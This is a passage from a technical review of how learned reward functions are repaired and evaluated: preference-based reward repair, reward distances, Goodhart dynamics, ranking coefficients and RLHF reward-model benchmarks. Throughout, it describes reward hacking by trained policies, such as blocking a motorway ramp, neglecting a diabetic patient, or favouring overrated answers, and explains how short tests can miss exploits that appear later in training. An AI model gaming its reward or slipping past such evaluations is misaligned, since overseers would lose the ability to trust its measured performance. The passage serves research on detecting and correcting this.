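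On a real robot, each failure can also injure someone or break something. Uesato and colleagues describe a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. By the 3/n rule, showing that the car meets this standard would take 300 million miles without an accident, and a policy that falls short of it would probably crash during the test. The policy that pressed too hard on a simulated patient's arm would have hurt a real patient. Searching for failures on real hardware would cause injuries and damage more often, because the method deliberately puts the robot in the situations where it is most likely to fail.

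## A reward repaired with human preferences, then optimised for longer

Some correction methods train a new policy after every change to the reward, so test runs are already part of the repair. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person wrote by hand and that agents exploit. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps this reward and learns a correction g to add to it:

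R̂(s, a, s') = R_hand(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s').

They then trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than they had during the repair. In one of three tasks, the extra training eventually made the policies worse.

### How the repair works

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. The method records k runs of this policy and k runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. A labeller compares every run of the trained policy with every reference run, which gives k² preferences. A neural network then learns a new correction from all the preferences collected so far, and the next round uses the corrected reward. If the policy has found an exploit, its runs should lose these comparisons, and the exploit should earn less reward in the next round.

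The network minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is the usual preference loss, which is small when the corrected reward gives the preferred run the higher total. L⁺ applies to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. It penalises the square of the total correction on both runs, so the network leaves their rewards unchanged unless other evidence is strong. L⁻ applies to pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly and penalises only the correction on the preferred run.

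Suppose the hand-written reward gives a bad run 10 and a good run 6, and the correction has to put the good run ahead by 2. L_pref is the same whether the network raises the good run by 6, lowers the bad run by 6, or moves each by 3. L⁻ is 36 in the first case, 0 in the second and 9 in the third, so the network lowers the bad run.

This preference reflects an assumption that hand-written rewards are usually too generous, as when a racing agent collects points by circling through the same checkpoints. The two extra terms also keep the agent exploring. When the researchers used L_pref alone in a gridworld where the agent has to water tomatoes, the network raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and later policies went only to the tomatoes the reference policy visited. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the data can eventually override the assumption.

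PBRR can still stop too soon. The following example is based on two small cases in the paper, with illustrative numbers. The agent chooses once among four options, and the reference policy always picks option 3.

| Option | Hand-written reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 (reference) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

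The first policy picks option 1 and loses to the reference. The network lowers its reward for option 1 below 2, and the next policy picks option 4. In the first case option 4 is the best option, so one comparison was enough. In the second case option 2 is better, but the labeller prefers option 4 to option 3, and the learned reward already ranks them that way, so nothing changes after that and the agent never tries option 2.

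Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless labels, policies that are optimal for the current reward, and comparisons that cover every run either policy could produce. Option 4 meets this standard in both cases. A version of PBRR with extra exploration has a stronger guarantee, but the researchers turned the exploration off in their main experiments because it was too hard to compute there.

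### Four tasks with simulated preferences

Three of the tasks come from a set of flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), and the fourth is the tomato gridworld.

| Task | Behaviour that the hand-written reward encourages | Preferences per round | Training steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | Standing at a sprinkler that makes all tomatoes look watered | 361 | 100,000 |
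| Traffic | Blocking a motorway's on-ramp to keep average speed high | 361 | 8 million |
| Glucose | Saving money on insulin at the expense of a diabetic patient's health | 1,521 | 1.5 million |
| Pandemic | Keeping strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 | 384,000 |

A program, not a person, generated these preferences. It sampled them from the true reward with the same formula as in McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah study, but compared whole runs, or thirds of runs in the glucose task. One round of the pandemic task uses 6,241 pairs, which would take a person about 17 hours at ten seconds each. The pairs come from only 158 runs, so ranking the runs might take less time, but each run covers 192 days of policy decisions and people may not judge it by its total reward. The researchers varied the labels' noise only in the gridworld. A small increase made no difference, but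 performance fell when they doubled the noise. Doubling it means that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time is labelled correctly 75% of the time.

The researchers compared PBRR with five other methods. Two learn a whole reward from preferences, and two learn a correction to the hand-written reward without PBRR's loss. One method in each pair penalises the policy for straying from the reference policy. The fifth method trains on the unrepaired reward with such a penalty, an approach taken from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of the penalty, an advantage PBRR did not have.

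Returns are scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, and are plotted as curves. PBRR finished above 0 in every task and matched or beat all five other methods. After two updates it was ahead of all five in three tasks, and in traffic it was level with one that learns a reward from scratch. The first results came from three random seeds. With nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every other method in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no other method was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun.

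PBRR's scores were also steadier from round to round. Some other methods reached a high score, then lost it when given more preferences. Without the true reward, nobody could tell which round to stop at. In the gridworld, one method learned a reward from scratch using 1,800 preferences. In the runs being compared, visiting more tomatoes was always better, so the method learned to reward every step onto a tomato cell, while the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The policy trained on the learned reward stayed at a single tomato.

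PBRR depends on the hand-written reward containing some information about the task. It did not recover near-optimal performance in the gridworld when it started from a random neural network instead. The hand-written reward can be too harsh as well as too generous. In the glucose task it penalises good treatment for its cost, and PBRR still worked. The reference policy can also be poor, since replacing it with an untrained network changed the results very little.

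These scores are averages, and in the glucose and pandemic tasks each policy had only 20 test episodes. Even if all 20 had gone well, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would have been 14%.

### Training past the length used in the repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the retraining test that the HalfCheetah rewards had failed. They froze the repaired rewards for the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, and trained new policies with three seeds. With the same number of steps as in a repair round, the new policies were near-optimal in all three tasks. This test may have been easier than the HalfCheetah one, because the new policies may have started as copies of the reference policy, as every policy in these tasks did during the repair. The paper doesn't say whether they did.

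When training continued, the traffic policies stayed as good or improved, and the pandemic policies improved. The glucose policies got worse, but only after substantially more steps than a repair round had used. A tester who stopped at the original length would have accepted the glucose reward without seeing the decline that would have led them to reject it.

The likely reason is that every preference in the glucose task involved a policy with at most 1.5 million steps of training. If a behaviour appears only after more training, no labeller has compared it with anything, so no comparison has trained the network to lower its reward. The researchers did not test this explanation. They had shortened the training to save time, so 1.5 million steps is not a natural limit for the task.

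They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible if nothing else changes, but the algorithm and the size of the network also affect how hard a policy optimises its reward. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, small networks let the controlled car merge onto the motorway, while large ones learned to stop it on the ramp. As the networks grew, five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true return, in four cases abruptly. A better algorithm or a larger network could therefore reach the bad behaviour within the recommended number of steps.

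How long a model can safely be trained also differs between rewards. *MEND* (2026) trains image generators on automatic judges of image quality. Between updates 100 and 200, one model's score from its own judge kept rising while its score from a newer version of that judge fell. Over the same updates, the newer version's score for a model trained on a different judge rose from 3.02 to 3.34. *ReDiF* (2025), also on image generation, found that the same rewards stayed useful for longer when the images were smaller and the policy had less to search through.

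### Why the true return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with the geometry behind STARC distances. Each policy is a point in a flat-sided solid, and each reward is a direction. Training moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises while the policy is inside the solid. Once the policy reaches a side, further training can only move it along that side, which may lower the true return.

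In the example, states A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the solid is a triangle. One learned reward gives them 2, 0 and 1, and another gives them 1, 2 and 0. Both are at 60 degrees to the true reward, a distance of 0.5. The table shows the average true reward per step as training moves a random policy across the triangle.

| Stage of training | Learned reward 2, 0, 1 | Learned reward 1, 2, 0 |
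|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1 | 1 |
| Policy reaches a side of the triangle | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Training complete | 2 | 1 |

When the policies reach the side, the first has stopped entering B and the second has stopped entering C. The first then enters A more often and C less often, which is what the person wants. The second enters B more often and A less often, and ends with no more true reward than it had at the start. A tester who ran both policies halfway through would see the same true return, and neither the distance nor that rollout would show which reward is safe to optimise further.

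Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small environments with random rewards and found it in 19.3% of their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as other possible patterns. In the last case, a short test would reject a reward that works after longer training.

A distance can help a tester decide when to stop optimising. Suppose the angle between the learned and true rewards is known to be at most θ. The learned return rises fastest when the policy moves straight in the learned reward's direction. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping once the learned return gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times that fastest rate. The true return cannot have fallen by then, whichever reward within that angle is the true one.

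For θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87. In the triangle, the gain drops to 0.5 times the fastest rate as soon as either policy reaches a side, so the rule stops both at 1.33. Stopping there avoids a loss of 0.33 per step with the second learned reward but gives up a further gain of 0.67 with the first. In the researchers' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the tester sets this limit too low.

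### An exploit that appears late

A rollout can also show no sign of an exploit because the policy has barely begun to find it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study an agent that makes a single choice and improves by following the exact gradient of its average reward. They prove that if the starting policy rarely picks the options with wrong rewards, those errors have almost no effect up to a given training time. For this to hold over longer training, the starting probability of picking those options must shrink exponentially with the training time.

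In the simplest version of their model, the strength with which training favours an option depends on the option's current probability times its lead over the average reward. A rare option therefore gains very slowly at first. Suppose there are many equally good options, and the learned reward wrongly adds 10 to one that the starting policy picks once in 10,000 tries. Solving the model's equations gives the following probabilities for that option, where 100% is the training time at which the agent picks it half the time.

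| Training time | Probability of the overrated option |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 1 in 2 |

At 90% of the training time, 100 test runs have only about a 10% chance of including the overrated option at least once. After slightly more training, the agent picks it in half of its runs. Real training works from samples, so the timing of this change also depends on when the policy first happens to try the option. Test runs at 90% that don't include the option accurately reflect the policy at that point, but they are poor evidence about the policy after further training.

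### One wrong transition in 10,000

A distance between rewards doesn't depend on training time, but it can stay small despite the same error because it is an average. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 over the coverage distribution, and the learned reward matches it except on one transition in 10,000, where it is too high by 10. If we ignore shaping and assume the error is unrelated to the true reward, the formula used for Mirage, the maze reward with a false goal, gives a correlation of 1/√(1 + 10² × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.995 and a Pearson distance of about 0.05.

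An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every transition gives the same distance, but it would usually matter little because it is small next to the differences between good and bad transitions. The concentrated error can determine the agent's behaviour. If the agent can return to the overrated transition every fourth step, it gains an extra 2.5 per step on average, which is two and a half standard deviations of the true reward. It will seek out that transition for the same reason that agents trained on Mirage headed for the false goal.

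Repairing this transition would almost completely change what the agent does. If the learned reward has no other error, the repair reduces the distance from 0.05 to 0. But most learned rewards also have smaller errors elsewhere. With an additional error of standard deviation 0.5 on every transition, the distance is 0.234 before the repair and 0.230 after it, so someone judging the repair by the distance would conclude that it had achieved almost nothing.

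Sampling makes this worse. A batch of 4,096 transitions, the size Gleave and colleagues used for their quick estimates, has a 34% chance of containing the wrong transition. If there were no other errors, about two in three batches would give a distance of 0, and most of the others would give about 0.08.

The distance also doesn't show whether the transition's reward is too high or too low. An error of −10 gives 0.05 too, but would make the agent avoid the transition, which is harmless unless the best route goes through it. PBRR mostly finds overrated transitions, because underrated ones can go undetected, like option 2 in the second case above.

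The traffic task shows how much the coverage distribution matters. According to *Correlated Proxies*, average speed and commute time are clearly related when cars drive as people normally do, so average speed looks like a good reward. But a policy that optimises average speed earns less true reward than ordinary human driving. The policy blocks the ramp, which ordinary drivers don't do, and this breaks the relation between speed and commute time.

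An average can hide an error even when the error is common. Luo and colleagues measured how often Robometer, the reward model that led a robot to open the wrong drawer, scored a successful run above a failed one. It did so 85% of the time for failures overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure stayed high because most failures were of other kinds and easy to recognise.

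They also found a way to predict which failures training would make more common, using only runs of the starting policy. An outcome becomes more common if the learned reward scores it above the outcomes it can replace. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of such runs from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. Someone has to sort the runs by outcome first, and the check can't be used to predict a failure that the starting policy never produces.

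For the drawer task, they repaired the reward by redrawing each run's images before scoring them, with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. In simulation, this reduced the rise in wrong-drawer failures from 10.9 percentage points to 1.9, which is within the margin of error, and success still rose, by 14.1 points. On the real arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 11% of 120 trials, compared with 24% for the original reward.

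## Checking a reward when the true one is known only through human judgements

Outside benchmarks, the reference reward that EPIC, DARD and STARC need usually exists only as a person's judgement. That person can tell that a robot has opened the wrong drawer, but can't put a number on every transition. Testers therefore use what people can provide: enough data to train a substitute reference reward, a ranking of runs, answers to a few chosen questions, or preferences that weren't used to train the learned reward.

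### A trusted stand-in

Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's builders train a stand-in for the true reward on a very large set of human data. If the stand-in's distance from the true reward is known, the triangle inequality guarantees that any distance measured from the stand-in is wrong by at most that amount.

Suppose the stand-in is at most 0.10 from the true reward, and a corrected reward is 0.15 from the stand-in. The corrected reward is then between 0.05 and 0.25 from the true one, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.995 and 0.875. If a second candidate is 0.30 from the stand-in, it is between 0.20 and 0.40 from the true reward. The two ranges overlap, so the second candidate could be closer to the true reward. The tester can be sure which candidate is closer only when the two measured distances differ by more than 0.20, twice the stand-in's maximum error.

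The 0.10, the stand-in's distance from the true reward, is hard to know. Gleave and colleagues propose querying the true reward a limited number of times and fitting the stand-in to the answers. This works if the true reward is a slow program, because the same queries can show how good the fit is. If the true reward is known only through a person's judgements, nobody can compute that distance, so the tester has to assume a value. The inequality also requires all three distances to use the same coverage distribution, so a stand-in that is accurate on ordinary runs gives no limit for places those runs never reach.

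### Rewards that agree with one another

Gleave and colleagues also suggest measuring the distances between rewards from different methods or datasets, and grouping the ones that are close together. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. Studying one reward in a cluster in detail could also give some assurance about the others through EPIC's regret bound, though that bound is very loose.

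The published distances for the maze rewards show how this could work. Under random coverage, the regression and preference rewards are 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, so they can be at most 0.105 from each other. The two adversarial IRL rewards are at least 0.20 apart, and each is at least 0.50 from both good rewards. A tester who had never seen the true reward would find that the two good rewards were the closest pair.

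Under random coverage, Mirage, the reward with a false goal, would cluster with the regression and preference rewards. It is 0.017 from the true reward, so it can be at most 0.053 from the regression reward and 0.086 from the preference reward. Under mixed coverage it is at least 0.34 from both, and the tester would see that it doesn't belong with them. Clustering therefore depends on coverage as much as comparison with the true reward does.

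A mistake that all the learned rewards share is harder to find, because better coverage doesn't reveal it. Suppose each learned reward equals the true reward plus a shared error and a smaller error of its own. Over the coverage distribution, the true reward and the shared error each have a standard deviation of 1, the separate errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and all of these are uncorrelated. Ignoring shaping, any two of the learned rewards are 0.10 apart, but each is 0.39 from the true reward. The four models that Ngui and colleagues trained on corrections to a robot arm's path all made the same mistake about the laptop, so agreement among them would have been evidence about the corrections rather than about what the teacher wanted. For agreement to be evidence of what the teacher wanted, a tester needs rewards learned from different data, for instance some from corrections made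 with the laptop in other places.

### Ranking runs

People can often say which of two runs is better even when they can't score either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to define the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For each pair of runs that the person has compared, the tester computes both returns under the learned reward and checks whether they have the same order. The coefficient is

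σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in the opposite order, X the number tied only under the learned reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It requires no true reward and no policy training.

In the example with states A, B and C, suppose three runs start in B. One goes to A and stays there, one stays in B, and one goes to C and stays there. The person ranks them in that order, best first. The learned reward, which gives 2, 0 and 1 for entering the three states, ranks the run in C above the run in B. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so σ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If the reward gave 2, 0 and 0, the runs in B and C would tie and σ would be 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. Without the run in C, only one pair would remain, and σ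 would be 1 even though the reward is faulty.

Ranking single runs also does not show how the reward treats risk. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order, so σ = 1. A car that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, but a person would probably prefer the car to stay parked. With this fourth option included, the reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

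Changing the crash reward to −100 lowers the risky car's average to −1 and brings σ back to 1. But this reward still favours driving over parking whenever the chance of a crash is below 9.1%. The crash reward would have to be below −9,990 to favour parking when the risk is one crash in 1,000 trips. The tester can detect this problem only by including a car with a risk that small in the ranking, and people may find such a risk hard to judge.

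As with ERC, shaping can change the coefficient if the two runs in a pair start in different states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't change it if both runs have the same distribution of starting states and never end. In a finite run, part of the last state's potential remains in the return. With γ = 0.99, 13% remains after 200 steps and 61% after 50. A person who compares short clips may therefore appear to disagree with a reward that differs from the true one only by shaping.

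The number of runs matters too. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions for a small gridworld using 1,200 runs, then again using fewer. With 12 runs, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83, so about 9% of the pairs of rewards changed order. With 25 runs, it averaged 0.93. Twelve runs form 66 pairs of runs and 25 form 300, so a person could compare every pair in either case. The runs came from agents at several stages of training on the task's own score, so their behaviour ranged from poor to good. But these agents were not trained to exploit errors in the reward being checked, so the runs may not include the behaviour that would reveal such errors.

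### Two small user studies

In the gridworld, an agent has to eat as often as possible but can't eat while it is thirsty. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose one reward function for this agent from each of several pairs. The participants chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient.

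The choices were easier than most that a tester faces after a correction. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward kept the agent fed for fewer than 2 steps per episode on average, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for policies trained on the better reward. The study therefore offers little evidence that the coefficient can separate two rewards that are both roughly right. The "expert" ranking also came from the task's own score, so the coefficients measured agreement with the true objective rather than with a person's judgement.

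A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), did use a person's judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights until they were satisfied. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the returns that their weights gave to each run. Policies trained on rewards from the group that saw the coefficient touched down on the landing pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other group.

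The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test), but it depends on very few people. The second group's average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which is what five rewards would give if one always led to a landing on the pad and the other four never did. Policies trained on the first group's rewards also often failed to land on the pad, while those trained on the simulator's standard reward landed there every time.

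People who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, and those who didn't see it changed them 50 times. Anyone who keeps changing weights to raise a score is fitting the reward to the pairs used to compute that score, so a final check needs new pairs. New pairs matter even more for another method in the same paper, which trains a reward directly on a smooth version of the coefficient. In the lander task, rewards trained this way led to landings on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for rewards trained with the usual preference loss, but the difference was not significant.

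### Ranking runs instead of training policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient as their main measure of success because training policies took too much computation. They worked on the same pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks as the study of rewards repaired with preferences. Their method never samples the environment. A language model proposes a small set of features, such as the share of the population in a critical condition. The method then makes up total feature values for imaginary runs, collects preferences between those runs and fits a weight to each feature.

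The researchers ranked 500 recorded runs with both the learned and the true reward. For the glucose task, they used two versions of the true reward, and a language model labelled the preferences from a written description of the aims. The coefficients between the rankings were 0.85 and 0.89 for the learned rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same description. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.85 means that the learned reward orders 92.5% of pairs of runs correctly.

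Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the coefficient measures alignment more directly than policy performance does, because it tests how a reward ranks all the runs, not only the best ones. This fits the meaning of "fixed" that requires a correct ranking of all policies. But the 500 runs came from a policy at various stages of training on the true reward, and nobody trained a policy on the learned rewards. Such runs may not contain behaviour that appears only after long training on a learned reward, as may have happened with the repaired glucose reward.

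A person also couldn't replace the true reward in this evaluation, because ranking 500 runs takes nearly 4,000 comparisons even with an efficient sorting method. Ranking 25 runs is manageable, but the coefficient is less precise and depends more on which runs are chosen.

### When a few questions are enough

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a few comparisons between pairs of runs can determine whether a learned reward is right in a given environment. In Brown and colleagues' island gridworld example, the true reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue water cell. Any learned reward of this form has three weights, and each comparison gives a linear inequality in those weights.

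Suppose one run crosses four white cells on the way to the goal, and another crosses two white and two blue. Let w and b be the learned rewards for a white cell and a blue cell. Ignoring the discount, if the learned reward gives the first run a higher return, then 4w > 2w + 2b, so w > b. This holds for every white cell and every blue cell on the map, including those that neither run visited. On the island, two comparisons are enough to verify any reward of this form. One checks that reaching the goal is worth more than crossing more white cells, and the other that white cells are worth more than water.

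To find the comparisons, Brown and colleagues start from the best policy under the true reward. For each state s, they take an optimal action a and a worse action b, and write Φ(s, a) and Φ(s, b) for the expected discounted feature totals after each, if the agent then follows the best policy. A reward with weights w′ passes if

w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every such combination. Most of these inequalities follow from a few others, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones. The sign has to be strictly greater than zero, since a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise pass.

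In the three-state example, the features are entering A, entering B and entering C. With A open, the test requires A to be worth more than B and more than C. The learned reward, which assigns 2 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C, passes, as it should, because its best policy is correct in that environment. With A blocked, the test requires B to be worth more than C, and the reward fails. A tester can check the reward in both environments by combining the two tests, which adds one comparison and no policy training.

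Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify a robot in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the reward isn't linear in known features. This result is mainly of theoretical interest because the tester has to know the true reward explicitly, be able to construct any environment, and see the robot's entire optimal policy in both test environments.

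When only a person knows the true reward, the tester first has to learn about it from that person's preferences. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. A simulated person answered 100 questions, and one of the resulting tests used only six of them and classified every candidate reward correctly. In a pilot with real human answers, a test reached 72% accuracy. A test with that accuracy could help discard bad candidates, but passing it once would be weak evidence that a correction had worked.

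The guarantee fails if the learned reward isn't a weighted sum of the features in the test. Suppose the learned reward is a neural network that gives −1 for every white cell except one on the far shore, where it gives 5. If neither comparison on the island includes that cell, the reward passes both. A policy trained on this reward may then go to that cell and stay near it.

Brown and colleagues call shared linear features their biggest assumption, and defend it in several ways. The features can be complicated, including the outputs of a deep network whose last layer is linear, and a robot can detect that it lacks a feature and ask people for input about it. An approximate match may also be enough for a useful test. Deep network outputs fit the definition of linear features, but they are less helpful to a tester. If a network's last layer combines 512 features, 512 well-chosen reward values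 are enough to recover its weights. The tester would still have to express what the person wants in terms of the same 512 features, most of which probably have no meaning to a person.

### Preferences held back from training

Developers of language models usually check a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, by measuring its accuracy on preference pairs held out from its training data. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is twice this accuracy minus 1. Tien and colleagues studied a learned reward for a robot reaching a target. It ordered 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, a coefficient of 0.93, but policies trained on it succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

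Noise in people's labels makes good rewards hard to tell apart. If 90% of the labels are right, the true reward matches 90% of them, and a reward that orders 95% of the pairs correctly matches 86%. To distinguish the two, a tester needs about 1,000 labelled pairs for each reward, or about 240 if the tester uses the same pairs for both.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well such scores predict a reward model's performance in use. Most of their 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

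They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as a comparison model that averaged 60.3, so a higher score made little difference in this range. Some reward models had top benchmark scores but were built on a different base model from the policy's, and these often brought no improvement. Results also dropped sharply when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike the policy's.

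Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of reusing the reward model itself. Their results may still be too favourable, because they reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which leaves out any decline later in training. A developer without other tests might not notice such a decline.

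Best-of-N sampling is easier to predict because it leaves the policy unchanged. If a policy gives an overrated answer once in 10,000 tries, a set of 16 answers contains one only 0.16% of the time, but PPO can make that answer common. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but policies trained with PPO on two of them quickly got worse. The experiment measured quality with a larger reward model, so this result also depends on trusting a stand-in for the true reward.

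More specialised benchmarks have not solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise answers that suit a particular user. Accuracy on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the quality of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. The comparison included only six reward models, and with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The results therefore give little support to the paper's description of its benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals, but these reflect how precisely each model's accuracy was measured and don't make up for having so few models.

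### What a low test error guarantees

Even with perfect labels and unlimited test data, a low average error guarantees a good policy only under certain conditions. The limit on regret from the EPIC proof, 2KΔ/(1 − γ), also applies here, where Δ is the average absolute error on the test data. If the test data are fixed and include every transition, K is finite, so a low enough error guarantees arbitrarily small regret.

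The required test error depends on the rarest transition that matters. Suppose the learned reward in the three-state example is correct for A and B but gives 3 for entering C, where the true reward is 0. If one test transition in 10,000 enters C, the average error is 0.0003. With γ = 0.9, the policy trained on this reward goes to C and stays there, and its regret is 20, the largest possible. Making C rarer in the test data lowers the error further but leaves the regret at 20. Therefore, no test error above zero guarantees low regret for every possible set of test data.

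Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which limits the damage from errors in the reward model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). Suppose the starting policy gives one kind of bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 1 and every other answer 0. About one pair of sampled answers in 5,000 includes a bad answer, so the reward model can still order 99.98% of pairs correctly. How often the trained policy gives the bad answer depends on β.

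| Weight of the penalty, β | Probability of a bad answer after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | more than 99.9% |

If all scores for a prompt lie within a range B, training makes no answer more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before, so the average error on the trained policy's answers is at most exp(B/β) times the test error. For B = 1, this factor is 148 with β = 0.2, which a very accurate reward model could make up for, but about 22,000 with β = 0.1. A test error that is low enough for one penalty can therefore be far too high for a weaker one. The bound assumes that the test answers come from the starting policy, which is seldom true of a public benchmark.

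### Forecasting what a correction will change

A tester who has just corrected a reward can compare the old and new versions without a true reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use this comparison to predict how a language model's behaviour will change. For each prompt, they sample about 16 answers from the current policy, score each with both rewards, and compute the covariance between a feature of the answers, such as length, and the change in score. They predict that the feature will change in proportion to this covariance, averaged over prompts.

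Suppose four answers to a prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the correction changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The lengths differ from their average by −150, −50, 50 and 150 words, so the covariance between length and score change is (30 + 0 + 0 + 30)/4 = 15. Because it is positive, we expect the correction to lead to longer answers, even if the person who corrected the reward never thought about length.

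Wang and colleagues made eight altered versions of a reward model that valued features such as headers and lists either more or less than the original did. They trained policies from six starting points, 54 training runs in all, and fixed every forecast in advance. In two versions, answers grew so long that many reached the length limit, so the researchers excluded both versions under a preset rule. For the other six, 20 forecasts had the same direction at every starting point, and all 20 were correct after 200 steps. The forecasts accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length. This fell to 66% when the researchers replaced the reward model with ones trained on more data or built on a different base model. These results come from one small language model and one family of reward models.

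Forecasting whether a change would be an improvement was harder. Wang and colleagues used the average score from two stronger reward models as a stand-in for the true reward. They measured how far the original reward model's score exceeded this average and used the same kind of covariance to predict which edits would reduce the gap most. Between steps 20 and 30, the predicted and actual rankings of the six edits had a correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best were mostly the worst. A 30-step training run would have misled a tester in the same way, because the actual ranking had also reversed. The three replacement reward models kept their order throughout.

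The policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that made headers less valuable, and the extra distance roughly matched the late increase in the gap. Wang and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory, and in a later test the stand-in's score did not fall with distance. They recommend recomputing the covariance during training. When they recomputed it 400 steps after such an edit, the incentive had doubled with one penalty weight and changed sign with another. They can measure such a change at a checkpoint but can't yet predict it before training starts.
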